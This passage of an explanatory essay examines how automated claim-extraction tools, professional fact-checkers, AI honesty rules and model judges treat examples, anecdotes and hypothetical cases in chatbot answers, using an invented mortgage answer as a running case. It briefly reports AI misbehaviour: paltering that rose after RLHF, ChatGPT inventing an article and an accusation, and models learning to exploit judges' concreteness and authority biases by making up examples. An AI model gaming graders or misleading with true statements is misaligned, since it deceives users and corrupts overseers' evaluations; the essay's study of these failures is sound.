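The second stage can also remove examples. If the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. It discarded one sentence, under the heading "Small modular nuclear reactors", about nuclear power being carbon-free and reliable in any weather. The model couldn't tell whether the sentence was about small reactors or about nuclear power in general, with small reactors as an example. Explanations often move between a case and the class it belongs to, so this rule might affect examples more than other sentences, but Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure that.

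### How much of an answer reaches the checker

How much of a text gets checked depends heavily on the extraction method. Metropolitansky and Larson applied six methods, all using GPT-4o, to 396 Microsoft Copilot answers containing 6,490 sentences. Three annotators marked which sentences contained a verifiable fact.

| Method | Share of all sentences selected | Share of sentences with a fact that it selected | Share of selected sentences that had a fact |
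|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 40.4% | 67.8% | 98.2% |
| Claimify | 58.3% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| AFaCTA | 70.9% | 94.5% | 79.9% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 71.5% | 96.1% | 79.0% |
| DnD | 96.5% | 99.6% | 63.5% |
| SAFE | 98.7% | 99.5% | 64.3% |

For the four systems that extract claims, the first column shows the share of sentences that yielded at least one claim. AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT, as tested here, only classify sentences. The last two columns use the annotators' labels as the standard and exclude some sentences, such as fragments. The annotators found a fact in 63% of the remaining sentences.

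By this standard, VeriScore is too strict, because it skipped about a third of the sentences in which the annotators saw a checkable fact. SAFE hardly selects at all, since it found a claim in almost every sentence, including most of those in which the annotators saw no checkable fact. Someone told only that a program fact-checked an answer cannot know whether it examined 40% of the sentences or 99%.

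Claimify comes closest to the annotators' labels, but the comparison can't show whether it treats examples correctly. The annotators' guidelines included the same sentence about John, with only the job title marked as verifiable, so some of the agreement comes from the model and the annotators applying the same rule. One annotator, who was also an author of the paper, settled most of the disagreements. The study also didn't record which sentences were illustrations, so the table doesn't show how many examples or analogies each method leaves out.

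### The mortgage answer under the published rules

Some recent work still counts certain hypothetical statements as verifiable. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence in each claim it makes, and uses a prompt from FactBench to decide whether a claim is verifiable. The prompt accepts a hypothetical statement if it includes its own condition, for instance that the price of gold could drop if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. It rejects speculation without a condition, subjective judgements and references to unidentified things.

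The table below shows four sets of rules applied by hand to the invented mortgage answer. A model following the same prompts might decide differently.

| Part of the answer | FActScore and SAFE | VeriScore | Claimify | Liu and Wang's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaying cuts the interest | Keep | Keep | Probably keep, unless it counts as an introduction | Keep |
| The couple in Leeds | Keep | Probably drop, as a story | Probably keep, without "for example" | Probably drop, because nothing identifies the couple |
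| The £30,000 saving | Keep | Drop, as a hypothetical | Unclear | Keep, because it states its conditions |
| The leaking pipe | Keep | Drop | Probably drop | Drop |

The general claim is most likely to reach the checker. VeriScore probably drops all three illustrations, which is close to the original suspicion. The other rules differ on which illustrations to drop. Liu and Wang's prompt accepts the invented borrower and probably rejects the supposedly real couple, while Claimify probably keeps the couple. A model might also extract "the longer you leave a mortgage, the more you lose" from the pipe sentence and discard the comparison. None of the four has a rule for extracting the link between the couple and the claim about interest.

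Even an extracted sentence may still not be checked properly. FActScore would look for the £30,000 in Wikipedia, and SAFE would look in search results. Few pages are likely to give the saving for this exact loan, so both systems could mark the correct figure of about £24,500 as unsupported too. Finding out which figure is correct requires a calculation, and neither system has a step for one. A capable model might do the calculation anyway while reading the evidence, but neither method ensures that it will.

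The conditional rule has a similar limit. According to the prompt, stating the condition makes it possible to judge whether a claim is logically consistent and plausible. The £30,000 saving is wrong but plausible, so it could pass.

### What the score hides

Precision alone rewards brevity, since a model that states one true fact and stops gets 100%. SAFE and VeriScore therefore use a score called F1@K, which also takes into account how many supported claims an answer contains. If S is the number of supported claims, C the number of extracted claims, and K the number of supported claims needed for full marks on quantity, then

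P = S / C

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is zero if no claim has support. VeriScore sets K separately for each kind of task, at the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers.

Suppose a system extracts 20 claims from an answer and finds support for 18. If K is 20, precision and recall are both 0.90, so F1@K is also 0.90. Now suppose the answer also contains five false illustrations, each counting as one claim. If the system doesn't extract them, F1@K is still 0.90. If it extracts them, precision falls to 18/25, or 0.72, while recall stays at 0.90, so F1@K falls to 0.80.

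The same calculation also explains why designers want to leave illustrations out. Five harmless hypothetical cases that no search could settle would lower the score to 0.80 too, because "unsupported" covers both false and unresolved claims. But leaving illustrations out also means a model gets no credit for good ones. Five accurate examples supported by evidence would have raised the score to 0.96.

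Fatahi Bayat and colleagues avoid part of this dilemma by giving undecidable units half the weight of unsupported ones. Their hallucination score, where lower is better, is

H = (U + 0.5 × D) / √V

Here U is the number of unsupported units, D the number of undecidable units, and V the number of verifiable units, meaning all those labelled as facts or claims. If two of the first 20 claims are unsupported, ignoring the five illustrations gives a score of 2/√20, or 0.45. Counting the illustrations as undecidable gives 0.90, and counting them as unsupported gives 1.40. The undecidable option seems fairer than ignoring them or treating them as false. It also records the cases nobody could confirm, which is useful to an editor even if the single score isn't. But it only works for units extracted as facts or claims, so an equation that VERIFY has labelled as a data format still isn't counted.

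Extraction rules can also influence what models write. Liu and Wang use their rules in training, giving an output a reward of −1 if its claims score too low on verifiability, even if they are accurate. Their system then writes its final answer from the claims it has kept. This might reduce the number of anecdotes and analogies without improving those that remain, though Liu and Wang did not test for that. Training on a score that ignores illustrations would have a different weakness, because a false example would not lower the model's reward.

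### Misleading texts made from true statements

A fact-checker that extracts every claim correctly could still miss that a text is misleading, because the fault may lie in how the statements fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested this with narratives that report real events from a source in the wrong order. In one illustration, the true order is a man's violence, a break-up, and then the woman's outing with someone else. When the outing is placed first, it appears to have provoked the violence, even though every event reported did happen.

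They started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them by a controlled amount. The model then wrote a new narrative one event at a time, with instructions to treat each new event as happening after the previous ones. The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs that end up in the wrong order:

shuffle degree = reversed pairs / (n(n − 1) / 2)

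Ten events form 45 pairs, so reversing five pairs gives a degree of 0.11. This is in the hardest of the four difficulty levels, where the false version stays closest to the true one. Annotators checked 200 of the altered texts. They judged that the core events were unchanged in at least 98% at every level, and that the overall meaning had changed in at least 96%.

Zheng and colleagues then gave various checkers the source with either an accurate or an altered summary. They measured how often a checker scored the accurate one higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time. Methods that check whole sentences did slightly better, reaching at most 56.6%. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind FActScore in this test, reached 64.2% when it compared the full texts directly, because splitting the text into facts had removed information needed for the comparison.

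GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may be far better at comparing whole texts. A stronger model would help FActScore much less, because a list of separate facts doesn't preserve their order. Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore, which checks the order of events as well as the facts and outperforms the existing fact-by-fact and sentence-by-sentence methods by more than 8%. But the test covered only the order of events, not atypical examples or examples that don't support the claim.

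Training may make such texts more common. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, was more frequent and more harmful after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A checker that tests only whether each statement is true would find no errors in a paltering answer.

A model that reads the whole text can also be misled. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer correctly without help, after adding a statement that was true but applied to a different situation. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer the statement suggested on 29% of questions. A false statement about the right situation misled them on 75%. These are error rates for answering questions, not for checking facts, but the true statements resemble a real example that is irrelevant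 to the claim beside it.

The average also combines very different results. Five models gave the suggested answer on 16% to 26% of the questions, while the sixth, OLMo-2-13B, gave it on 73%. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models whether each added statement applied to the question. Where OLMo-2-13B judged that the statement didn't apply, it still gave the suggested answer 62% of the time. People in the welfare experiment similarly drew conclusions from a case they knew was unusual.

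## How human fact-checkers treat anecdotes, hypotheticals and comparisons

The *KSJ Science Editing Handbook* (2020), from the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, divides professional fact-checking into political and editorial. Political fact-checkers test claims that politicians and other public figures have already made, while editorial fact-checkers work for a publication and check its articles before they appear. If nobody can verify a story like the one about the couple in Leeds, a political checker can pick another claim, but an editorial checker has to raise the problem with the writer or editor.

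### Choosing what to check

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025) says it can examine only a tiny fraction of each day's interviews, debates, articles and posts. It favours claims that have a wide audience, are often repeated or could do harm, so a mistake by the Prime Minister on national radio takes priority over a councillor's mistake on local radio. In *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which vets fact-checking organisations around the world, similarly requires them to select claims mainly by reach and importance, and to publish how they do it.

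The American organisation PolitiFact asks whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it is significant, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. It does not check opinions, and it allows politicians some "license for hyperbole".

None of these rules excludes anecdotes. A health minister's story about a patient, told on national radio, could easily qualify if fact-checkers had a way to verify it. But when a chatbot tells such a story, only one person hears it, and the next person to ask may hear about a different patient. The general claim that accompanies the story probably changes little from answer to answer, so it is more likely to spread widely enough to attract a fact-checker.

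PolitiFact considers both whether a statement is true and whether it leaves a misleading impression. Full Fact's *How we fact check* explains that the charity examines a claim's "underlying assumption" as well as its evidence, because people can use accurate information to make a misleading point. Under either approach, a checker could ask whether a true story supports the claim attached to it, a link that claim-extraction software tends to drop.

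### What counts as a claim

Full Fact also had to define a checkable claim precisely enough for software to find one. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers did this with the charity's fact-checkers. Full Fact's definition during the 2015 election, "an assertion about the world that can be checked", proved insufficient, so they replaced it with seven categories. Eighty volunteers then labelled sentences from four British political television programmes. The table covers the 4,080 sentences on which a majority agreed.

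| Category | Share of sentences | Example | Treated as a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 9.9% | "Free schools are outperforming state schools." | Yes |
| Prediction | 4.4% | A forecast that school funding will fall by 5% | Yes |
| Correlation or causation | 2.6% | "Grammar schools don't aid social mobility." | Yes |
| Laws or rules | 1.9% | How many children UK law lets one adult look after | Yes |
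| Personal experience | 3.0% | "I can't save for a deposit." | No |
| Other claims | 23% | "He has advocated for a junk food tax." | No |
| Not a claim | 54.8% | "What do you think?" | No |

This scheme excludes personal experience because the fact-checkers found that readily available evidence can't confirm most statements about it, such as "I woke up at 7am today". But people often use their own experience to illustrate a general claim. In a debate about house prices, "I can't save for a deposit" is a real example offered in support of such a claim, and under this scheme only the general claim is considered for checking.

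The definition excludes some sentences that are easy to check. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues left out the category "other claims", which includes politicians' voting records, because volunteers often disagreed about whether a sentence belonged there or was not a claim at all, and because Full Fact wrote about such claims less often. A "non-claim" may therefore be a verifiable statement that Full Fact doesn't usually cover.

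The scheme has no category for analogies or invented cases. Its "comparisons" are statistical, like the sentence about free schools, and its "hypothetical statements" are claims about the future. If we apply the scheme to the mortgage answer, the general claim counts as causal and the £30,000 saving probably counts as a prediction, so both go forward for checking, but the couple and the leaking pipe do not. Liu and Wang's prompt for language models gives much the same result.

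This definition affects what fact-checkers read. Full Fact's software highlights claims in television transcripts, and one fact-checker reported no longer having to read the whole transcript, "just the highlighted bits". The charity still had other people follow the entire programme, so someone would still see an anecdote that the software did not highlight.

Public figures' stories about themselves are easier to check. The Observatory's *How We Observe*, by fact-checkers at the University of Wisconsin, lists biographical statements among the types they want to check. Its example is "I'm the one state senator who has actually worked on a dairy farm." A checker could ask the senator which farm it was, then look into the other senators' careers. The first step in *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022) is to ask the claimant for evidence. Under the IFCN code, fact-checkers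 should also try this where possible, though the code notes that it often isn't with online claims.

### Checking an article line by line

The most thorough form of editorial checking is the "magazine model". The writer marks a near-final draft with a source for every fact and gives the checker the documents, recordings and contact details. The checker then goes through the draft line by line, sometimes phoning experts or people in the story. At The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, every factual statement generally needs at least one credible primary source or two credible secondary ones.

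A magazine might describe a couple in Leeds without naming them, but under this model the writer would have to tell the checker how to reach them. When a chatbot describes a couple like this, there may be no way for anyone, including the chatbot, to identify them.

Phoning the people in an anecdote can settle whether it is true, but probably not whether it is typical. In *Please don't shoot the fact checker* (Savage Minds, 2016), an anthropologist who works as a fact-checker says she needs experts to tell her whether the journalist fabricated, exaggerated or misinterpreted what the source said. By that stage, she finds most new information a distraction. One scholar sent her a long and generous answer, none of which she could use.

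The Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT also tells editorial checkers to consider the article as a whole, asking whether the evidence supports the thesis, whether the narrative obscures the truth and whether anything important is missing. The editor Laura Helmuth told the Columbia Journalism Review that checkers "notice when a chain of logic has some missing links". A good checker could object to an unusual case presented as normal.

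But the written instructions do little to prompt that objection. Neither the handbook's seven-step procedure nor its checklist for reporters, which covers things like names, ages and dates, includes checking whether a case is typical. CUNY's *What do you check?*, a teaching list drawn from Sarah Harrison Smith's *The Fact Checker's Bible*, includes "any argument or narrative that depends on fact" but has no separate entry for typicality, analogies or hypothetical cases.

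Some editors do want checkers to ask this question about scientific studies. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) quotes Katie Palmer, then an editor at *WIRED*, who hoped checkers would find out whether a study was "a single anomaly" or agreed with decades of other research. The same question would be just as useful for a patient or a borrower.

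A composite character combines several real people into one. The lists above don't mention composites, but the journalist Brooke Borel gives a reason to object to undisclosed ones. In CMOS Shop Talk's *Brooke Borel talks about The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking*, she argues that nonfiction promises readers "this is what happened". Every detail of a composite may be true of somebody, so checking the details separately could confirm them all. The writer's annotations would reveal the composite, because they would lead to several different people. A typical patient described in a model's explanation may also combine details from many texts, but it comes with no annotations.

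The usual advice about checking numbers doesn't help much with a hypothetical case such as an invented borrower. The CUNY list tells students to ask for the original source of a statistic, but the £30,000 saving doesn't have one.

Borel and colleagues list analogies, along with statistics and quotations, among the things to double-check in editorial fact-checking. Borel's *The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking* has a section of about a page on analogies but no heading for anecdotes, composites or hypothetical cases, which may come under "Gray Areas" or "Plagiarism and Fabrication". Borel also wrote the handbook's chapter on fact-checking, so much of this guidance reflects one person's view of the job.

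Many checkers may not know enough science to judge a scientific analogy, since 87% of the 35 that Borel and colleagues surveyed had no science degree. They can phone a scientist but may not be allowed to read the analogy out. Nineteen editors said they banned sharing even a short excerpt of an unpublished story with sources, so an expert who hears only a paraphrase may miss a misleading word in the original. Other editors allowed excerpts for technical material, and *WIRED* let checkers read out short sections if a summary would change the meaning.

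Much explanatory writing doesn't get this treatment. Borel and colleagues found that only 34% of outlets covering science assigned the work to dedicated fact-checkers. The Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT puts "a quick explainer", probably the closest journalistic equivalent of a chatbot's answer, under the lighter "newspaper model", in which journalists confirm their own facts and editors may do spot checks. Books can get even less checking, because publishers don't employ fact-checkers and leave the job to the author, according to Nieman Storyboard's *How to work with fact checkers* (2025).

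### Two stories that went through a check

In 2014 *Rolling Stone* published "A Rape on Campus", about an alleged rape at a University of Virginia fraternity party. According to the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, the magazine's fact-checkers had questioned some thinly sourced material in the drafts, but editors overruled them. After publication, key parts of the reporting turned out to be inaccurate or poorly sourced. *Rolling Stone* eventually retracted the story, and the lawsuits cost the magazine millions of dollars.

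The checkers were right to doubt the story, so the failure lay in what the editors did with those doubts. The handbook describes the problem as one of sourcing and doesn't discuss whether the story was typical.

Fact-checker Emily Krieger caught an error in the Radiolab podcast episode "Return of the Flesh-Eaters". The episode credited its protagonist, Edward Knipling, with being the first to observe that female screwworm flies mate only once. Krieger searched the Smithsonian archives and found that the credit belonged to his colleague G. W. Eddy. She told the Reynolds School of Journalism that she listens to the whole episode and lets it "marinate", then checks superlatives, conflicting credit and other claims that may cause trouble.

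The correction again fixed a factual error without changing the general claim about the flies. Someone who checked only the biology would have missed the error. Crediting the protagonist with the discovery makes a tidier story. A language model could make the same mistake if its training texts mention Knipling much more often than Eddy.

### Checking without a telephone

Much of this work doesn't require the author's cooperation. Anyone can go through a chatbot's answer line by line, scrutinize the superlatives and ask whether the examples support the general claim. Checking an analogy may even be easier than at a magazine, because a user can show a biologist the exact wording, which a magazine's editors may forbid.

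Asking the author for evidence works less well when the author is a model. A reporter asked where a story came from can produce a recording or a phone number. A model that wrote the story without consulting anything can only write more text, such as ChatGPT's invented *Washington Post* article. If the model searched the web, a record of the pages it used could take the place of a writer's annotations, but the checker would still have to read those pages, as GPTZero did with the sources for KPMG's case studies.

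Human writers sometimes hand in poorly annotated work too. Pringle (2014), in *Surviving the Grind of Fact-Checking*, reports that checkers then often have to find their own sources, who tend to see the subject differently, and that the article may change a great deal. Writers rarely enjoy this, but it may test the article better than going back to the writer's sources would. Borel and colleagues warn that a checker who relies only on those sources can miss mistakes and bias.

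Fact-checkers can't settle everything through independent research. *Is That a Fact?*, an extract from *The Fact Checker's Bible*, discusses two published pieces that show this. A checker who doubts John McPhee's claim that an aquifer is effectively "untapped" can ask him for sources or find an expert on watersheds. The book calls Joan Didion's account of a party "slightly more worrying". No expert can confirm what happened at a private party, so the checker would need to find someone who was there.

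The sentence about the couple in Leeds would fail under The Walrus's rule because it has no source, but it would never come up for checking under Full Fact's scheme. An editor could cut the couple or make them openly hypothetical, leaving only the arithmetic to check. Requiring a source puts the burden of proof on whoever includes the example, so it works even when nobody can show that the example is false.

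Checking every chatbot answer as fully as a magazine would is far too expensive. *Discover* magazine allowed three to four hours to check a 235-word item, about the length of a short chatbot answer. At $27.76 an hour, the average rate that editors reported to Borel and colleagues, that check would cost $83 to $111. Someone with a question about their mortgage could not justify the cost, although a firm publishing a report like KPMG's easily could.

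## What raters, model judges and honesty rules ask of examples

AI companies cannot spend $83 checking every short answer either. Instead, they write rules for how a model should behave, have people or other models grade samples of its output, and often use the grades to train the model further. Because the rules and grades apply to whole answers, they could in principle cover the anecdotes and analogies that claim extraction drops.

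### What the honesty rules require

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as teaching the chatbot how to think as well as what to do. The constitution's honesty rules cover sincere assertions, in which Claude presents something as true. They exempt performative assertions, which both sides understand are not Claude's own views, such as the arguments in a persuasive essay a user requested. Claude must also not try to create a false impression through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication.

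OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits a model, by default, from lying "by commission" (making intentionally untrue statements) or "by omission" (deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding). It allows untrue statements when a reasonable user would not expect the truth, as in role-play or counterfactual reasoning. For instance, if a user wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, the model may invent an unemployment rate of 2.3%.

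These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter for examples, because a request like Volokh's for "at least five examples" presupposes that five exist.

Under either company's rules, the example of the couple in Leeds sincerely claims that they exist, so it ought to be true. If a model invented them, it may not have lied by OpenAI's definition, because it can produce a plausible couple without intending to deceive. But OpenAI also requires all factual claims about the world to be correct, whatever the model's intention, and says a model should leave out inessential details it is unsure of. An explanation of overpayment doesn't need Leeds or the nine years, so a model that followed this rule strictly would drop most invented examples of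 this kind.

Volokh's request is harder because he asked for newspaper quotations, so the details were essential. In that situation, OpenAI wants the model to look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It also recommends round numbers when a model is unsure of a quantity, so "over 100" extinct species is acceptable but "127" is not. Rounding helps with a rough estimate, but saying that an invented couple took "about a decade" doesn't make them real.

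Neither company's rules clearly require an example to be typical. Suppose the couple exist but are very unusual. The sentence about them is true, so it doesn't break the accuracy rule. OpenAI's rule on omission applies only if the model deliberately conceals that most borrowers take longer, and Anthropic's rule on false impressions also depends on the model's intent. OpenAI does list selective emphasis as a way of steering users, but in a section about models pursuing their own agenda. A model that picks a striking case because explanations often contain one has no such agenda.

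The exemption for counterfactual reasoning covers the invented borrower but not the £30,000 saving. The mortgage answer breaks OpenAI's rule against calculation errors that lead from correct assumptions to invalid conclusions. When an error seems likely, OpenAI suggests that models do sanity checks or solve the problem in more than one way.

The exemption fits GPT-4's imaginary patients less well because they are misleading only as a group. The closest rule in the *Model Spec* is about unnecessary assumptions. For example, if a user asks what to ask their nurse, the model shouldn't refer to the nurse as "her". But a model could follow that rule for every real person a user mentions and still make nearly all of its imaginary arthritis patients women.

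Anthropic's ban on misleading implication is the rule most relevant to the leaking-pipe comparison. Under OpenAI's rules, the fault would be an omission, if the model knew where the comparison failed and didn't say so. Under either company's rules, the model has to notice the false inference first. GPT-4o's immune-response analogy was correct but apparently misled some students, and it probably wouldn't have broken either company's rule.

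OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rules as partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of how the models currently behave. Truthfulness is a default that only explicit instructions can override, so asking for a lively explanation does not permit the model to invent an example.

Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests that measure compliance with the *Model Spec*. According to OpenAI, the tests are meant to cover as many of its assertions as possible with a small number of representative examples. Such tests are unlikely to penalise an atypical example unless a written rule clearly forbids it.

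### What people do with explanations

Human graders can object to things no rule mentions, but a fluent explanation may persuade them. In an early experiment by Si and colleagues, 80 crowdworkers checked claims with help from either ChatGPT's explanations or retrieved Wikipedia passages. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations that were wrong.

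In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people both kinds of help. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a true-or-false verdict from a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could click to open. About a third of the participants also got an explanation of the verdict, and another third got an explanation of the model's uncertainty. The rest got only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

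One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. According to the explanation of the verdict, this came from a misquotation. The original passage said that a poorly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A meme had applied the bad case to windmills in general, and participants could see this in the evidence.

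Participants accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was correct and 36% when it was wrong. Explanations made no significant difference. Participants accepted wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% with neither. This is more encouraging than the earlier result, but more than a third is still a high error rate for people who could always choose to do more research.

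Explanations led people to read less of the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. Some people apparently treated the explanation as a summary and skipped part of the evidence, but this didn't make them measurably more likely to accept a wrong verdict.

The experiment made checking unusually easy because the evidence was on the same screen and the explanations referred to specific parts of it. Warren and colleagues note that when earlier studies offered links to outside sources, only about 10% to 28% of people clicked them. The task also directed participants' attention to whether the AI was reliable, which someone asking a chatbot about a mortgage may not consider. An example in a chatbot's answer often comes with no document to check it against. Participants therefore probably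 checked the explanations more carefully than people usually do.

People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more (*r* = 0.26) and the evidence less (*r* = −0.29). These correlations are small, and they don't show whether trust made people skip the evidence or reading the evidence made them less trusting. But if trusting readers do check less, they are the most likely to miss an error in an explanation.

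The participants' comments suggest that numbers could give an illustration undeserved credibility. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so some people judged the evidence's reliability from its format, its language and especially the presence of statistics. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although none were named. Warren and colleagues conclude that the numbers alone made the evidence credible. The instructions may have contributed by saying that all the evidence was reasonably reliable. Even so, a reader who thinks this way will probably find "£30,000" more convincing than "a lot of interest", whether or not anyone has calculated the figure.

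### What model judges reward

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers also use *model judges*, which are language models that grade another model's output. A judge may compare two answers or score a single answer. Either way, an example could raise an answer's grade by making the explanation clearer, or just by making it look thorough.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, separate a judge's biases from its mistakes. They describe a judgement as

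J(I, R, C) = f(Q, Z, C)

Here, I is the instruction, R is the set of answers, and C is the surrounding context, such as a note that most people prefer the second answer. Q is how well the answers do the task, and Z covers features that shouldn't matter, such as length or tone. A judge is biased if changing Z or C systematically changes its verdict while Q stays the same. It makes an error, as distinct from showing bias, if it misjudges Q because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly.

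In one example of an error, an answer states that the square root of 36 is 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". A judge that prefers this answer has failed to check the multiplication.

Two of the biases they study apply closely to examples. *Concreteness bias* is a preference for specific details, including numbers and technical terms. An answer that appeals to it might claim, precisely but wrongly, that 0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90. *Authority bias* is a preference for citations, whether or not the answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with an invented reference book, the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, which supposedly shows that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. ChatGPT's accusation against Turley included both specific details and a citation, to a dated newspaper article.

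To measure each bias, the researchers took 500 pairs of answers that people had already compared and added the biasing feature while trying to keep the quality the same. A strong model then removed pairs in which the change had reversed the correct preference. The researchers counted only pairs that a judge had ranked correctly before the change, so a changed verdict is unlikely to reflect ignorance. They tested 18 judges for 12 biases and found substantial biases that varied considerably from judge to judge. Training the judges on examples of the biases made the judges less biased without much loss of general ability.

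This method needs some adaptation for explanations, where concrete details are sometimes relevant. A correct calculation can help someone understand compound interest, and a judge should reward an answer for including it. The judge would be flawed if it gave the same reward when the total was wrong or the borrower's story was made up. A test that only adds detail and checks for a higher score cannot distinguish deserved rewards from undeserved ones.

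*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a model judge may rate an answer with extensive context and examples above a shorter one that is equally correct. It also describes how an answer citing non-existent telecoms standards might beat a correct answer with no citations. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones, and judges had trouble with both authority cues and misinformation.

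*BiasScope* (2026) describes judges that check whether the conclusion is right but overlook flaws in the reasoning. One such flaw is an example that doesn't support the true claim it is meant to illustrate. *BiasScope* treats the judges' oversight as a bias, while Zhou and colleagues would call it an error. The difference affects the remedy, since a judge that can't follow the reasoning needs to be more capable, while one that can follow it but ignores it may only need different instructions.

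Some evidence suggests that people also reward examples. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) used short descriptions of answers to predict which of two answers people had preferred. In a model fitted to HH-RLHF, an older collection of such choices, the feature "provides detailed explanations and examples" had a positive weight of 0.197. But the feature combines examples with detailed explanation, so people may mostly have been rewarding thoroughness. The weight also doesn't show whether they preferred accurate examples to invented ones.

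These preferences matter more when they are used to train models. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model trained on a biased judge's scores may learn to exploit the bias instead of improving its answers. If the judge rewards specific detail without checking it, the model can easily raise its score by inventing an example about, say, a couple in Leeds. This is a plausible cause of invented examples, but these studies don't show how much of the problem it explains.

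### An experiment on matched errors

None of the studies described here compared how often people or models catch the same error in an illustration and in a direct claim. Such a comparison would test the suspicion about illustrations much more directly than evidence about persuasion or judge bias can.

The hard part is making the errors comparable, because an invented patient and a wrong statement about vaccines differ in too many ways. It would be better to express the same false belief both as an example and as a general statement. In an explanation of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the false belief could be that the boiling point falls by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, when it actually falls by roughly 1°C for every 300.

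| Type of illustration | Faulty illustration | Matching direct claim |
|---|---|---|
| Real example | In La Paz, about 3,600 metres up, water boils at about 64°C. | The boiling point falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres. |
| Hypothetical worked case | Suppose you camp at 3,000 metres. Water there will boil at about 70°C. | The boiling point falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres. |
| Analogy | Taking a pan up a mountain is like turning up the stove, because the water boils sooner. | Pasta cooks faster on a mountain. |

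The correct temperatures are about 88°C in La Paz and 90°C at the campsite. The analogy contains no false statement, since the water does boil sooner with the same heat. But it suggests that food cooks faster, when it cooks more slowly because the boiling water is cooler. The matching direct claim therefore has to state outright that food cooks faster.

A similar pair could test typicality. One version would describe a real couple who cleared their mortgage unusually quickly, and the other would falsely claim that most people who overpay finish that quickly. Without this pair, the experiment would miss illustrations that are true but misleading.

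Each reader would see only one version of a topic. Some answers would contain no planted error, to reveal readers who object to everything. The position of the error would also need to vary, because examples usually come after the general claim and readers may be less attentive by then. Half the readers would be told to look for errors and the other half only to grade the answer, since telling people to look for errors probably makes them more careful than usual.

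The main outcome would be the share of planted errors that readers mark and correctly explain. For the analogy, readers would have to object to what it suggests about cooking times, not just highlight the sentence. Asking how long pasta takes to cook on a mountain would then show whether readers who missed the problem had drawn the false conclusion.

Some errors are harder to spot whatever surrounds them. Few people know the boiling point in La Paz, for instance. To allow for this, other readers would see each sentence alone. If I is the detection rate for errors in illustrations and D the rate for errors in direct claims, then

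scrutiny gap = (I_alone − I_answer) − (D_alone − D_answer)

Suppose readers catch 75% of faulty illustrations when they see them alone but only 45% when they see them inside an answer, while for faulty direct claims the figures are 80% and 70%. Detection falls by 30 percentage points for illustrations and 10 for direct claims, so the scrutiny gap is 20 points. A gap near zero would mean that illustrations get about as much scrutiny as direct claims. The gap should be measured separately for each type of illustration, because a combined figure could look good on the strength of calculations even if readers miss many errors in analogies.

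To detect a 10-point gap with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need up to about 800 independent judgements for each of the four rates in the formula, or roughly 3,100 per type of illustration. The 208 participants in *Show me the evidence* made 1,664 judgements in total, and judgements by the same person are not fully independent.

Model judges could review the same material much more cheaply. Each judge should first score the answers and then list any errors in a separate run, because a judge that can find a false example may still not lower the score for it. The judges should also score each answer with the example removed. If an answer scores higher with a false example than without one, the judge is rewarding the model for making something up.

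## How to audit examples and worked cases

An experiment with planted errors could show how many bad examples readers miss, but an editor with one answer to publish needs a way to find them. This audit takes each illustration through five steps:

1. *Label the case.* Decide whether the text presents it as real, as hypothetical, or as a composite of several real cases.
2. *Confirm that a real case exists* and that its details are right.
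3. *Test typicality.* Find out how common such cases are in the group that the claim covers.
4. *Test the support link.* Ask whether the case really bears out the claim beside it.
5. *Recompute.* Redo every calculation and run every piece of code.

Checking in this order saves work. If an editor can't find a supposedly real couple, they can cut the example without researching how typical the couple is. They don't need to search for a borrower who is openly invented.

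### Labelling the case and looking for it

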